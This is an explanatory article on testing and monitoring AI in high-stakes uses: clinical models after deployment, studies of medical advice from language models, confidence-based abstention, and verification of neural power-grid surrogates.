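Several features of screening made this trial feasible. A technician takes each mammogram in the same few standard positions before any radiologist has formed an opinion, so the image can't contain information about treatment orders. The software also makes one assessment per visit, so researchers don't have to choose among hundreds of scores from the same patient. Individual women are easy to randomize because how a radiologist reads one woman's images has little effect on the next woman's care. On a hospital ward, the same nurse would look after patients with and without alerts and might become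 more watchful with all of them, which is one reason to randomize by group.

Breast cancer can also be confirmed much more reliably than sepsis, because a biopsy shows whether a suspicious lump is cancer regardless of the software's score. Women with clear results do not have biopsies, but follow-up over the next two years reveals many of the cancers that screening missed. A radiologist looked at every image, so the trial could test the software without any woman's result depending on it alone.

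The trial was limited to one AI product, one type of mammography machine, one country and experienced radiologists. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer. The follow-up made the evidence convincing but slow to produce. More than three years passed between the last enrollment and the interval cancer results, and a developer can release several new versions of its software in that time.

### Monitoring after deployment

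Patients, equipment and software change after a trial or validation study, so hospitals need to keep checking their models, but nobody has a standard way to do this.

Hospitals can most easily monitor a tool's inputs and the number of alerts it produces. This would have caught the surge in sepsis alerts in March and April 2020 within days, but it would not have shown whether the alerts were wrong. Checking that requires data on patient outcomes. In breast screening, those data are slow to arrive, and in sepsis, the alerts influence the outcomes.

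Small numbers of cases make the task harder. If a hospital had 30 cases of sepsis a month and a model that catches 60% of them on average, the share caught in any one month could easily fall anywhere between about 43% and 77% by chance alone. If the true sensitivity dropped to 50%, detecting the change reliably would take about six months of data. Pooling data from many hospitals would be faster but could hide a decline at just one of them.

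A hospital could get clean data by withholding alerts from a small random sample of patients. But if the alerts work, some of those patients would lose a benefit, and staff may refuse to switch off a tool they rely on. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe drift caused by changes in clinicians' behavior as a widely recognized problem with no standard solution.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Manufacturers can get its advance approval for a plan of specified updates to an AI model, but the plan is useful only if somebody notices that the model needs updating. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Its questions covered which metrics to track, where to find the data, what should trigger a response, and how users' behavior affects the results. The request was not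 guidance and created no new duties.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinicians' decisions. It said it does not intend to enforce device requirements for some programs that offer a single recommendation, provided the clinician can review the reasons for it. The revision affects which products need FDA review but does not supply a method for detecting when a model's performance has declined. Research on such methods continues, including in PRECISE-AI, a program of the US health research agency ARPA-H that aims to detect and correct these declines in clinical AI tools automatically.

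## Language models that give medical advice

A large language model (LLM) is a machine learning model trained on huge amounts of text so that it can reply to a prompt in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. According to surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), one in six American adults consults a chatbot for health information at least once a month. A chatbot can go wrong in many more ways than a sepsis model, which turns a fixed list of inputs into a single score, because a chatbot accepts any message about any illness and replies in free text.

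LLMs do very well on medical examinations. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), four models released in 2025 scored between 95.6% (Grok-4) and 97.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. But examiners select the relevant facts, make sure each question has a correct answer, and often include that answer in a short list of options, none of which patients do when they ask a chatbot for advice.

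### Changed exam questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how language models perform when the familiar correct answer is missing. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions. A clinician checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. The medical facts had not changed, so a model that worked out the answer from the patient's symptoms should have done as well as before.

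All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly but only 57 of the altered ones. OpenAI's o3-mini dropped from 65 to 54, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, were the only reasoning models in the test, meaning they had been trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

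Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on familiar answer patterns, but other explanations are possible. "None of the other answers" is seldom correct in real exams, so models may have learned to avoid it. It is also harder to choose, because a candidate has to rule out every other option instead of picking the most plausible one. No doctors took the altered test, so nobody knows how far their scores would have dropped. The sample was also small, and the confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop in score runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

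The test is good evidence that exam scores overstate robustness, but weaker evidence that the models cannot reason. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. Leading models now generally use the kind of reasoning that limited the drops for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so the largest drops probably don't reflect current leading models.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean and colleagues tested whether ordinary people can get good advice from a chatbot. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

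Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

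In the conversation transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. One reason is that people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

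The larger drop, from 69% to less than 35%, came between the chatbot's replies and the person's final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people then listed, 39% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. When two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

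Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also had an LLM play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

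The participants were paid £2.25 to play patients from a script. Real patients might describe their pain more fully or be too frightened to think clearly. All three models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would do better. Doctors have difficulty using LLMs too. In an earlier study that Bean and colleagues cite, doctors with an LLM's help diagnosed cases only slightly better than those without it, and worse than the LLM alone.

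### Emergencies and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the tool's first independent safety evaluation, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* that February. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the tool's triage, its judgment of how urgently a patient needs care. They presented each of 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. Three physicians independently rated the cases as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency.

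ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency. But it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Medical Economics reports that the underrated emergencies were mostly those with subtler signs. In some of them, the tool recommended waiting even though its explanation mentioned warning signs.

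Clinicians wrote the cases, so these errors are hard to blame on users. OpenAI could not correct them just by making the tool more cautious, because that would send even more people with minor complaints to a doctor.

The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so the 52% figure is based on a small number of distinct emergencies. It also applies to the early 2026 version of the product. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and the current version may do better.

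### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where many patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. Penda first tried software with fixed decision trees, which covered only some common conditions, and then an early LLM assistant. Its later tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinical officer's notes during the visit. It interrupts only when there may be an error, and the clinical officer decides whether to follow the advice.

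*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI was a partner in the study. Physicians judged the errors from written records, so a tool that improves the notes can make the care look better than it was.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

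Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The trial did not show that AI Consult helps patients, but a small benefit remains possible.

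Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. This did not clearly change outcomes, partly because 98% of patients had no treatment failure anyway, and 14 days may also be too short to see a difference. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer referred an infant with an unusual heart sound to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. The officer credits AI Consult with the catch. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Missing the defect might not have caused any harm within two weeks, so the trial could easily have failed to count this kind of benefit. A single case cannot show how often this happens.

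To assess safety, experts reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's most serious alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and disregarded it in 232. The experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases, so the human check on AI Consult was far from reliable, even though most of the advice was good.

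Reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the tool. But even if it harmed none of its 4,693 patients, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospitalizations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also excluded anyone who needed emergency care on arrival, the patients for whom bad advice would be most dangerous. GPT-4o was no longer a leading model when the results appeared in mid-2026. A newer model might give better advice, but the trial provides no direct evidence about it.

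### When a model should decline to answer

An LLM could avoid some errors by abstaining, or declining to answer when its confidence is too low. A stricter confidence threshold reduces errors but also reduces coverage, the share of questions the LLM answers. The sepsis system COMPOSER similarly reduces both errors and coverage by labeling some patients "indeterminate".

Suppose a model has an answer and a confidence for each of 1,000 medical questions. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens at different confidence thresholds.

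| Minimum confidence to answer | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers given | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 184 | 18.4% | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 114 | 12.7% | 30 |
| 80% | 70% | 44 | 6.3% | 160 |
| 95% | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 424 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% prevents 36 wrong answers but withholds 264 more correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and abstaining scores 0. If the probability of being correct is *p*, answering is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is above zero only when

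*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer has no penalty, the model should always guess. If a wrong answer is as bad as a correct one is good, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a wrong drug dose is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 95%. Most exams and benchmarks do not penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that this gives developers an incentive to build models that attempt every question.

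Abstention works only if the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones and the confidence threshold stays valid when the patient population changes. In medicine, abstaining also usually has drawbacks. A chatbot that tells everyone to see a doctor sends some people unnecessarily, and one that gives no advice to someone having a heart attack may delay their treatment. Free text is also harder to score than a single answer, because every sentence in a reply can be correct while the reply omits the question that would have revealed an emergency.

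### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models guess. It consists of 3,000 factual questions with no answer options to choose from. The guessing rate, which the company calls the hallucination rate, is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is 0% for a model that declines every question it would get wrong, and 100% for one that never declines or partially answers a question. Most of the figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

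| Model, autumn 2026 | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Accurate models can still have high guessing rates. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 67, so it must have answered only about 12% wrongly, but that is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A model can also achieve a low guessing rate by declining most questions, and the very small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of just 8%.

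Published hallucination rates can therefore differ widely without contradicting each other. OpenAI first reported a rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% later the same day, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. Neither figure can be compared with those in the table, because both come from a different test.

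In the invented example above, a model with a 50% threshold would give 114 wrong answers and decline 100 questions, a guessing rate of 53%. The rates for Astra, Sol and Opus are similar, so these models may answer roughly whenever they are more likely to be right than wrong. That is a poor rule for questions about drug doses, though it would suit a quiz that deducts one point per error.

Models have improved quickly on this test. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest guessing rate, at 17%. The company has since removed the easiest questions, but the best results are now 79% accuracy and a 4% guessing rate, achieved by different models.

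The test shows how a model tends to behave when it lacks a fact, which matters to anyone who asks about a drug interaction. But the rates in the table cover six subject areas, of which health is only one, and a model may guess more in some areas than in others. Most importantly, the test contains no patients. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models usually had the medical knowledge they needed, but people had failed to mention some of their symptoms. A model that never invented a fact could still give dangerous advice because it did not prompt the user to mention a symptom such as a stiff neck.

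### Better design or a missing specification

One view is that these failures come from older models and poor interaction design, and that developers are already fixing them. Reasoning models' scores fell less on the altered exam questions, and Gemini 4 shows that a leading model need not guess often. In the British study, the models alone did much better than the people using them, so a chatbot that asked about missing symptoms and gave one clear recommendation might close much of that gap. OpenAI credits Penda's early results to a capable model, a tool that fitted into clinicians' routines, and active efforts to get clinicians to use it.

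The other view is that open-ended medical advice has no specification, so nobody can verify that it is safe, however good the model becomes. An infusion pump can have a maximum rate, but a conversation about chest pain has no equivalent limit. Three doctors had to revise ten scenarios repeatedly before they agreed on the right action for each, and their agreement covers only those ten. Developers could require a chatbot to send everyone with signs of a subarachnoid hemorrhage to an emergency department. But to prove that it always does so, they would have to cover every way a person might describe the headache, and two very similar descriptions have already produced opposite advice.

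These views are compatible, because chatbots can fail less often without anyone being able to prove that they are safe. The evidence for improvement is strong for medical knowledge and for guessing, but much weaker for conversations with patients. ChatGPT Health, which was designed for health questions, underestimated the urgency of half of the emergencies in its test. Because chatbots lack a specification, the case for their safety has to rest on testing, which can show that failures are uncommon but cannot rule them out. Chatbots can still be useful without a specification, since human doctors have none either.

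Tests are more informative when the task is narrow. AI Consult works from a clinician's notes, and Penda instructed it to follow Kenya's national treatment guidelines, so experts could judge its alerts against those guidelines. A public chatbot doesn't limit what people ask or how they ask it.

Repeating the British study with current models would directly test the optimistic view. If better models and better design are enough, people using a chatbot should do nearly as well as the chatbot alone, and clearly better than people using a search engine. The original study appeared about 16 months after its last participant finished, and by then newer models had replaced the ones it tested. But collecting the data took less than eight weeks and payments to participants came to about £3,000, so developers could run such a test before every major release.

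## Neural networks that compute power-grid settings

Engineers can write down much of what a power grid requires, whereas nobody can define good medical advice exactly. Every transmission line has a maximum load, every substation has a permitted range of voltages, and generators must supply as much power as customers use and the lines lose. A neural network that computes grid settings is therefore a good test of formal verification, because researchers can try to prove that its settings meet these requirements. So far they have proved only part of this, and only on small grids.

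### The optimal power flow problem

Grid operators have to decide how much each power station generates and at what voltage. Many combinations would meet demand, and operators want the cheapest one that the equipment can handle. Engineers call this problem alternating-current optimal power flow (AC-OPF).

A model of a grid consists of buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Each bus *i* has a voltage *V*ᵢ and an angle *θ*ᵢ, which gives the timing of its alternating voltage relative to other buses. Active power (*P*) does useful work, such as turning a motor. Reactive power (*Q*) moves back and forth without doing work, but the grid needs it to hold voltages up. Jin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, state the problem as minimizing the total cost of generation, Σ *C*(*P*) over all generators, under four kinds of constraint:

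- Power balance: at every bus, generation minus demand equals the power that flows out along the lines, for both *P* and *Q*.
- Generator limits: *P*min ≤ *P* ≤ *P*max and *Q*min ≤ *Q* ≤ *Q*max for every generator.
- Voltage limits: *V*min ≤ *V*ᵢ ≤ *V*max at every bus.
- Line limits: *P*ᵢⱼ² + *Q*ᵢⱼ² ≤ *S*max² for the line between buses *i* and *j*, where *S*max is the most it can carry without overheating.

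The flows make the problem hard. On a line without losses, the active power is

*P*ᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢ*V*ⱼ sin(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ) ÷ *X*

where *X* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Because of the products and the sine, the set of permitted settings has a complicated, curved shape. Conventional solvers start from a guess and improve it step by step. They usually find a good solution that respects every limit, but they don't prove that it is the cheapest.

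Grid operators solve AC-OPF every 5 to 15 minutes (Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose, 2026, *WARP*). One solution takes seconds, which is fast enough. But operators and planners also want to know what would happen if any line or power station failed, under many forecasts of demand and weather. Such studies can involve millions of cases. At six seconds each, a typical time for a 2,000-bus grid on one processor core, a million cases would take about ten weeks.

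Developers therefore train neural networks on cases that a conventional solver has solved. Such a network is a surrogate, a fast learned model used in place of a slow calculation.

### Why a small average error can break a limit

Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts (MW). A distant power station can supply it for $20 per megawatt-hour over a line that carries at most 80 MW, and a local station charges $50. The cheapest permitted solution is 80 MW from the distant station and 20 MW from the local one, at $2,600 an hour. A surrogate that predicts 82 and 18 MW is wrong by only 2 MW for each station. Its answer costs 2.3% less than the true optimum but overloads the line.

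The cheapest solution usually lies right at one or more limits, such as the capacity of a power line, because the operator could save money by using any spare capacity on that line. A surrogate whose errors are equally often too high and too low will therefore overload such a line about half the time, however small its average error.

In *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) found this pattern in GridSFM, a foundation model released by Microsoft. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data, here dozens of grids, and then adapt to particular tasks. The researchers tested GridSFM on 500 scenarios for each of two synthetic grids, one laid out over Texas and the other over South Carolina.

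After further training on 100 solved Texas scenarios, the model's median cost was within 0.44% of the solver's. But in a typical scenario the power balance at the worst bus was off by 89 MW, and 24% of scenarios had at least one overloaded line. With 1,000 training scenarios, the imbalance fell to 56 MW and the share with overloads to 18%, but the cost gap rose to 1.36%. Kemabonta and colleagues attribute the uneven trend in cost partly to differences in how they selected models. On the South Carolina grid, every prediction from every version of the model overloaded at least one line.

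A predicted state with a power imbalance cannot exist. If an operator applied its generator settings, the grid would settle at voltages and flows that the surrogate had not predicted.

Some lines also turn small voltage errors into large current errors. Engineers usually express voltages and currents "per unit", as multiples of a reference value, so that 1.0 is the normal voltage. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) calculates that on a line with a very low reactance of 0.0002, a voltage error of 0.01 can produce a current error of about 50. A surrogate that predicts every voltage to within 1% could therefore still be useless for estimating the current on that line.

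### What a verifier has to prove

A test checks a finite number of inputs. Verification has to cover all the inputs in a region. If *f* is the network, *X* the region and *F* the feasible set, meaning all outputs that respect every limit, then the claim to prove is

*f*(*x*) ∈ *F* for every *x* in *X*

Giraud and colleagues let the demand at each bus vary between 60% and 100% of nominal. Their largest grid has 503 loads, each with active and reactive demand, giving 1,006 inputs. Testing every combination of just the highest and lowest values would take more than 10³⁰⁰ runs, so a verifier has to check whole regions of inputs at once.

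A tiny network is enough to explain the methods. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *z* and outputs ReLU(*z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), for *x* between 0 and 2

In this example, *x* is demand, *y* is the flow on a line, and the line's limit is 1.2. When *x* is below 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so *y* equals *x*. When *x* is above 1, the second neuron outputs *x* − 1, so *y* is *x* − (*x* − 1), which equals 1. The true range of *y* is therefore 0 to 1, and the flow stays within the line's limit. A person can see this from the formula, but not for a network with hundreds of neurons.

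### Exact answers from mixed-integer encoding

One method translates the network into an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It works as follows.

1. Find the range of each neuron's *z*. For the first neuron this is 0 to 2, and for the second it is −1 to 1.
2. Simplify the neurons whose *z* never changes sign. The first neuron's *z* is never negative, so its output is just *x*.
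3. Give each remaining neuron a switch *b*, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. For the second neuron, require its output *h* to satisfy *h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ *b* and *h* ≤ *z* + (1 − *b*).
4. Ask an optimization solver for the largest possible *y*.

The inequalities in step 3 reproduce the neuron exactly. If *b* is 0, they force *h* to be 0, and if *b* is 1, they force *h* to equal *z*. Engineers call this a big-M encoding, after the constants that multiply the switches. Those constants come from the ranges in step 1, and both equal 1 here. The solver finds that *y* is at most 1 with the switch in either position, which proves that the network stays within the limit. If the limit had been 0.9, the solver would have returned an input that exceeds it.

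The drawback is computing time, because each switch can double the number of combinations. The largest network in the study by Giraud and colleagues has three hidden layers of 250 neurons each, which allows up to 2⁷⁵⁰ combinations. A good solver rules out most of them in large groups, but the time can still grow exponentially. Including line flows adds products of voltages, which make the problem even harder. According to Giraud and colleagues, exact methods of this kind usually work only for moderately sized networks with linear constraints.

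### Faster answers from bound propagation

Another, inexact approach passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. In the toy network, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a minimum of 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are valid because *y* always stays between −1 and 2, but they are loose. For *y* to reach 2, *x* would have to be 2 in the first neuron and at most 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not track that both neurons have the same input. The limit of 1.2 falls inside the bounds, so the verifier can only return "unknown", which means that the network might be unsafe or the bounds might be too loose. In a deep network, the bounds get looser with each layer.

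A method called CROWN does better by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. The second neuron's output is never above the line *x*/2 and never below the line *s*(*x* − 1), where the slope *s* can be any number from 0 to 1. Subtracting these lines from *x* gives

*x*/2 ≤ *y* ≤ *x* − *s*(*x* − 1)

The left side is never below 0, which is the true minimum. The right side depends on the slope *s*: with *s* = 0 it reaches 2, which is no better than before, but with *s* = 1 it is always 1, the true maximum. CROWN picks slopes by a quick rule, and an extension called α-CROWN searches for better ones. In larger networks, the bounds are usually somewhat loose even with the best slopes.

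Branching removes looseness by cutting the problem into smaller parts. With interval bounds alone, the verifier could treat *x* from 0 to 1 as one piece, because the second neuron is off there and *y* is at most 1. Above 1, a piece of width *w* gives an upper bound of 1 + *w*, so five pieces of width 0.2 are just enough to prove the limit of 1.2. Proving a limit of 1.01 would take 100 pieces. With ten inputs, cutting each into five would produce almost ten million pieces.

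Better verifiers branch on whether a neuron is on or off and use linear bounds within each branch. The toy network then needs only one split, at *x* = 1. This method, β-CROWN, always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time, and a further extension covers the products in power-flow equations. But the number of branches can again grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, so tight bounds may take too long to compute, while bounds that are faster to compute are looser.

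### Training a network that is easier to verify

Giraud and colleagues used the verifier during training. Their network learns from its errors on particular examples, as an ordinary network does, but they also penalize it for the worst violation that CROWN cannot rule out anywhere in the range of demand. They use the quick version of CROWN during training and the slower, tighter version afterwards.

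One study compared two designs on grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. The "power network" predicts the output and voltage of each generator, and a conventional program then calculates the rest of the grid's state. This guarantees power balance, but the verifier can check only the generators because it cannot pass bounds through the program's repeated calculations. The "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus. Fixed formulas then give all the flows and generator outputs, so the verifier can bound those as well.

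Both designs were accurate, with costs within about 4% of those from the conventional solver PyPower. The power network was 40 to 140 times as fast as PyPower, and the voltage network was 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast.

The table gives the largest violations that the verifier could not rule out for the voltage network. The left figure in each cell is for ordinary training, and the right figure is for training with the worst-case penalty. All figures are per unit, and one unit of power in such test grids is usually 100 MW.

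| Grid | Voltage | Active power of a generator | Reactive power of a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 3.44 → 0.13 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 63.06 → 3.90 |
| 118 buses | 1.32 → 0.38 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 69.34 → 2.53 |
| 300 buses | 2.73 → 0.37 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 314.31 → 9.22 |
| 793 buses | 53.0 → 0.35 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 3,559 → 6.72 |

The best result was for line flows. On the 57-bus grid, the verifier proved that no predicted flow exceeds a line's limit for any demand in the range. On the larger grids, the bounds on line violations fell at least sevenfold but not to zero.

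The remaining figures are too large for a real grid. Voltages normally have to stay within a few percent of 1.0, so a possible violation of 0.35 is very large, and Giraud and colleagues agree that it may need to be reduced before wide use. They point out that an operator can cap a generator's output at its limit. However, another generator must then make up the difference, which changes the flows on the lines.

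These figures are upper bounds, and the true worst case may be much smaller. For the 793-bus grid, the largest voltage violation among 5,000 test scenarios was 0.05, so the true maximum lies between 0.05 and 0.35. The verifier had at most five minutes for each bound on the larger grids, so more computing time might narrow this range.

The same tests raise doubts about how much safer the new training made the network. On the 793-bus grid, the ordinary voltage network's largest observed voltage violation was 0.01, and its largest active-power violation was 0.75, compared with 0.76 after the new training. The bounds fell by a factor of 150 or more while the observed violations stayed the same or grew. On the other grids, some observed violations shrank and others grew. Giraud and colleagues conclude that the network learned the feasible solutions more precisely, but these results fit better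 with the simpler explanation that training made the networks easier to bound. That is still valuable, because nobody can rely on a network whose bounds allow 53 times the normal voltage.

The verified bounds also cover only generator outputs, voltages and line flows, not the power balance at buses that have only customers. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage network trained with the penalty matched individual loads to only 85% on average for active power and 72% for reactive power, compared with 90% and 82% after ordinary training. A proof that the predicted state respects the line limits is of limited use if the real grid would be in a different state.

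When Giraud and colleagues also narrowed the range of demand, nearly all the possible violations disappeared for the power network. For the voltage network, large possible violations remained even in very small ranges, because the formulas that turn voltages into flows keep the bounds loose. Training the largest voltage network took 28 hours with the penalty and 20 without it. The method does not yet cover limits on how fast generators can change their output, which connect one moment to the next.

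### Unfamiliar grids and unfamiliar files

The networks in that study take only demand as input, so each one applies to a single fixed grid. Real grids change whenever a line fails or a crew takes one out of service. Foundation models such as GridSFM and LUMINA (from Argonne National Laboratory and its partners) also take the grid's layout as input, so in principle they can handle grids that were not in their training data.

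Jin and colleagues tested whether penalizing broken constraints during training makes a network's settings more feasible. They measured infeasibility with a score that combines power-balance errors and line overloads, adjusted for grid size. A network trained on 30-bus and 57-bus grids scored 12.3 on an unfamiliar 118-bus grid when training rewarded only accuracy, and 0.9 when training also penalized broken constraints and kept raising the penalty while they stayed broken. On an unfamiliar 57-bus grid, the same change lowered the score from 1.5 to 0.02. Constraint-aware training is worthwhile, but it did not eliminate infeasibility in either test.

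Penalties help more on larger grids. Li, Dey and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning* that the score rises about 16-fold for every tenfold increase in buses under ordinary training, but only about threefold with penalties. On a 2,000-bus grid, penalties reduced violations 19-fold but made training take 2.4 times as long. Violations were still not negligible on the largest grids, which had up to 10,000 buses.

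The errors also tend to be largest where they matter most. *LUMINA* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found larger errors when demand was high and at buses with many connections, and recommends sending such cases to a conventional solver. All these results come from synthetic data, because data from real grids are hard to obtain, so surrogates may face a further distribution shift when operators use them.

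Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, tested whether learned models give the same answer when a data file describes the same grid in a different way. Renumbering the buses or replacing one generator with two half-size ones does not change the physical problem, so the answer should not change either. Metamorphic testing checks such relationships between answers without needing to know the correct one.

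The researchers defined 13 of these changes and applied them to 17 configurations. Two were trained models, GridSFM and a version of LUMINA, and 15 were untrained networks with random weights, which show whether a design guarantees consistent answers before any training. Every configuration failed at least six of the 13 tests at a strict tolerance of one millionth of a unit, and at least four at a tolerance 1,000 times looser. When the researchers reordered the rows in GridSFM's input file, the cost of its predicted generation typically changed by 23% of the cost of the solver's solution. They traced some of GridSFM's inconsistencies to an indexing bug and to three unstable steps in the software that prepares its inputs.

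In a separate experiment, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair trained four kinds of model on a 500-bus grid, with and without re-encoded examples. No prediction they evaluated met both feasibility tolerances, one for the power-balance equations and one for the limits. Missing a tolerance could be harmless, because each was again a millionth, which for power is only about 100 watts. But the misses were large even for the best group of models, where one scenario in 20 had a power-balance error above about 33 units (roughly 3,300 MW, or the equivalent in reactive power) in at least one version of its file.

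Verification therefore has to cover a region *X* that includes more than demand. A proof for one way of writing the file does not automatically apply to another, even when both describe the same grid.

### Keeping a conventional solver

Many researchers accept that a surrogate's raw output may be infeasible and combine it with a conventional solver. One option is a warm start, in which the solver begins from the surrogate's prediction instead of its usual starting point. A bad prediction then slows the solver but does not cause an overload, because the solver still enforces every limit.

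The time saved is modest so far. In the GridSFM study, warm starts from the model with the most additional training made the solver 1.55 times as fast on the South Carolina grid and 1.12 times as fast on the Texas grid, though the Texas speedup was not statistically significant. The model without additional training made the solver almost four times slower on the South Carolina grid. Starting from the solution to a simplified, linear version of the problem worked about as well as the best neural network, with speedups of 1.48 on the South Carolina grid and 1.17 on the Texas grid.

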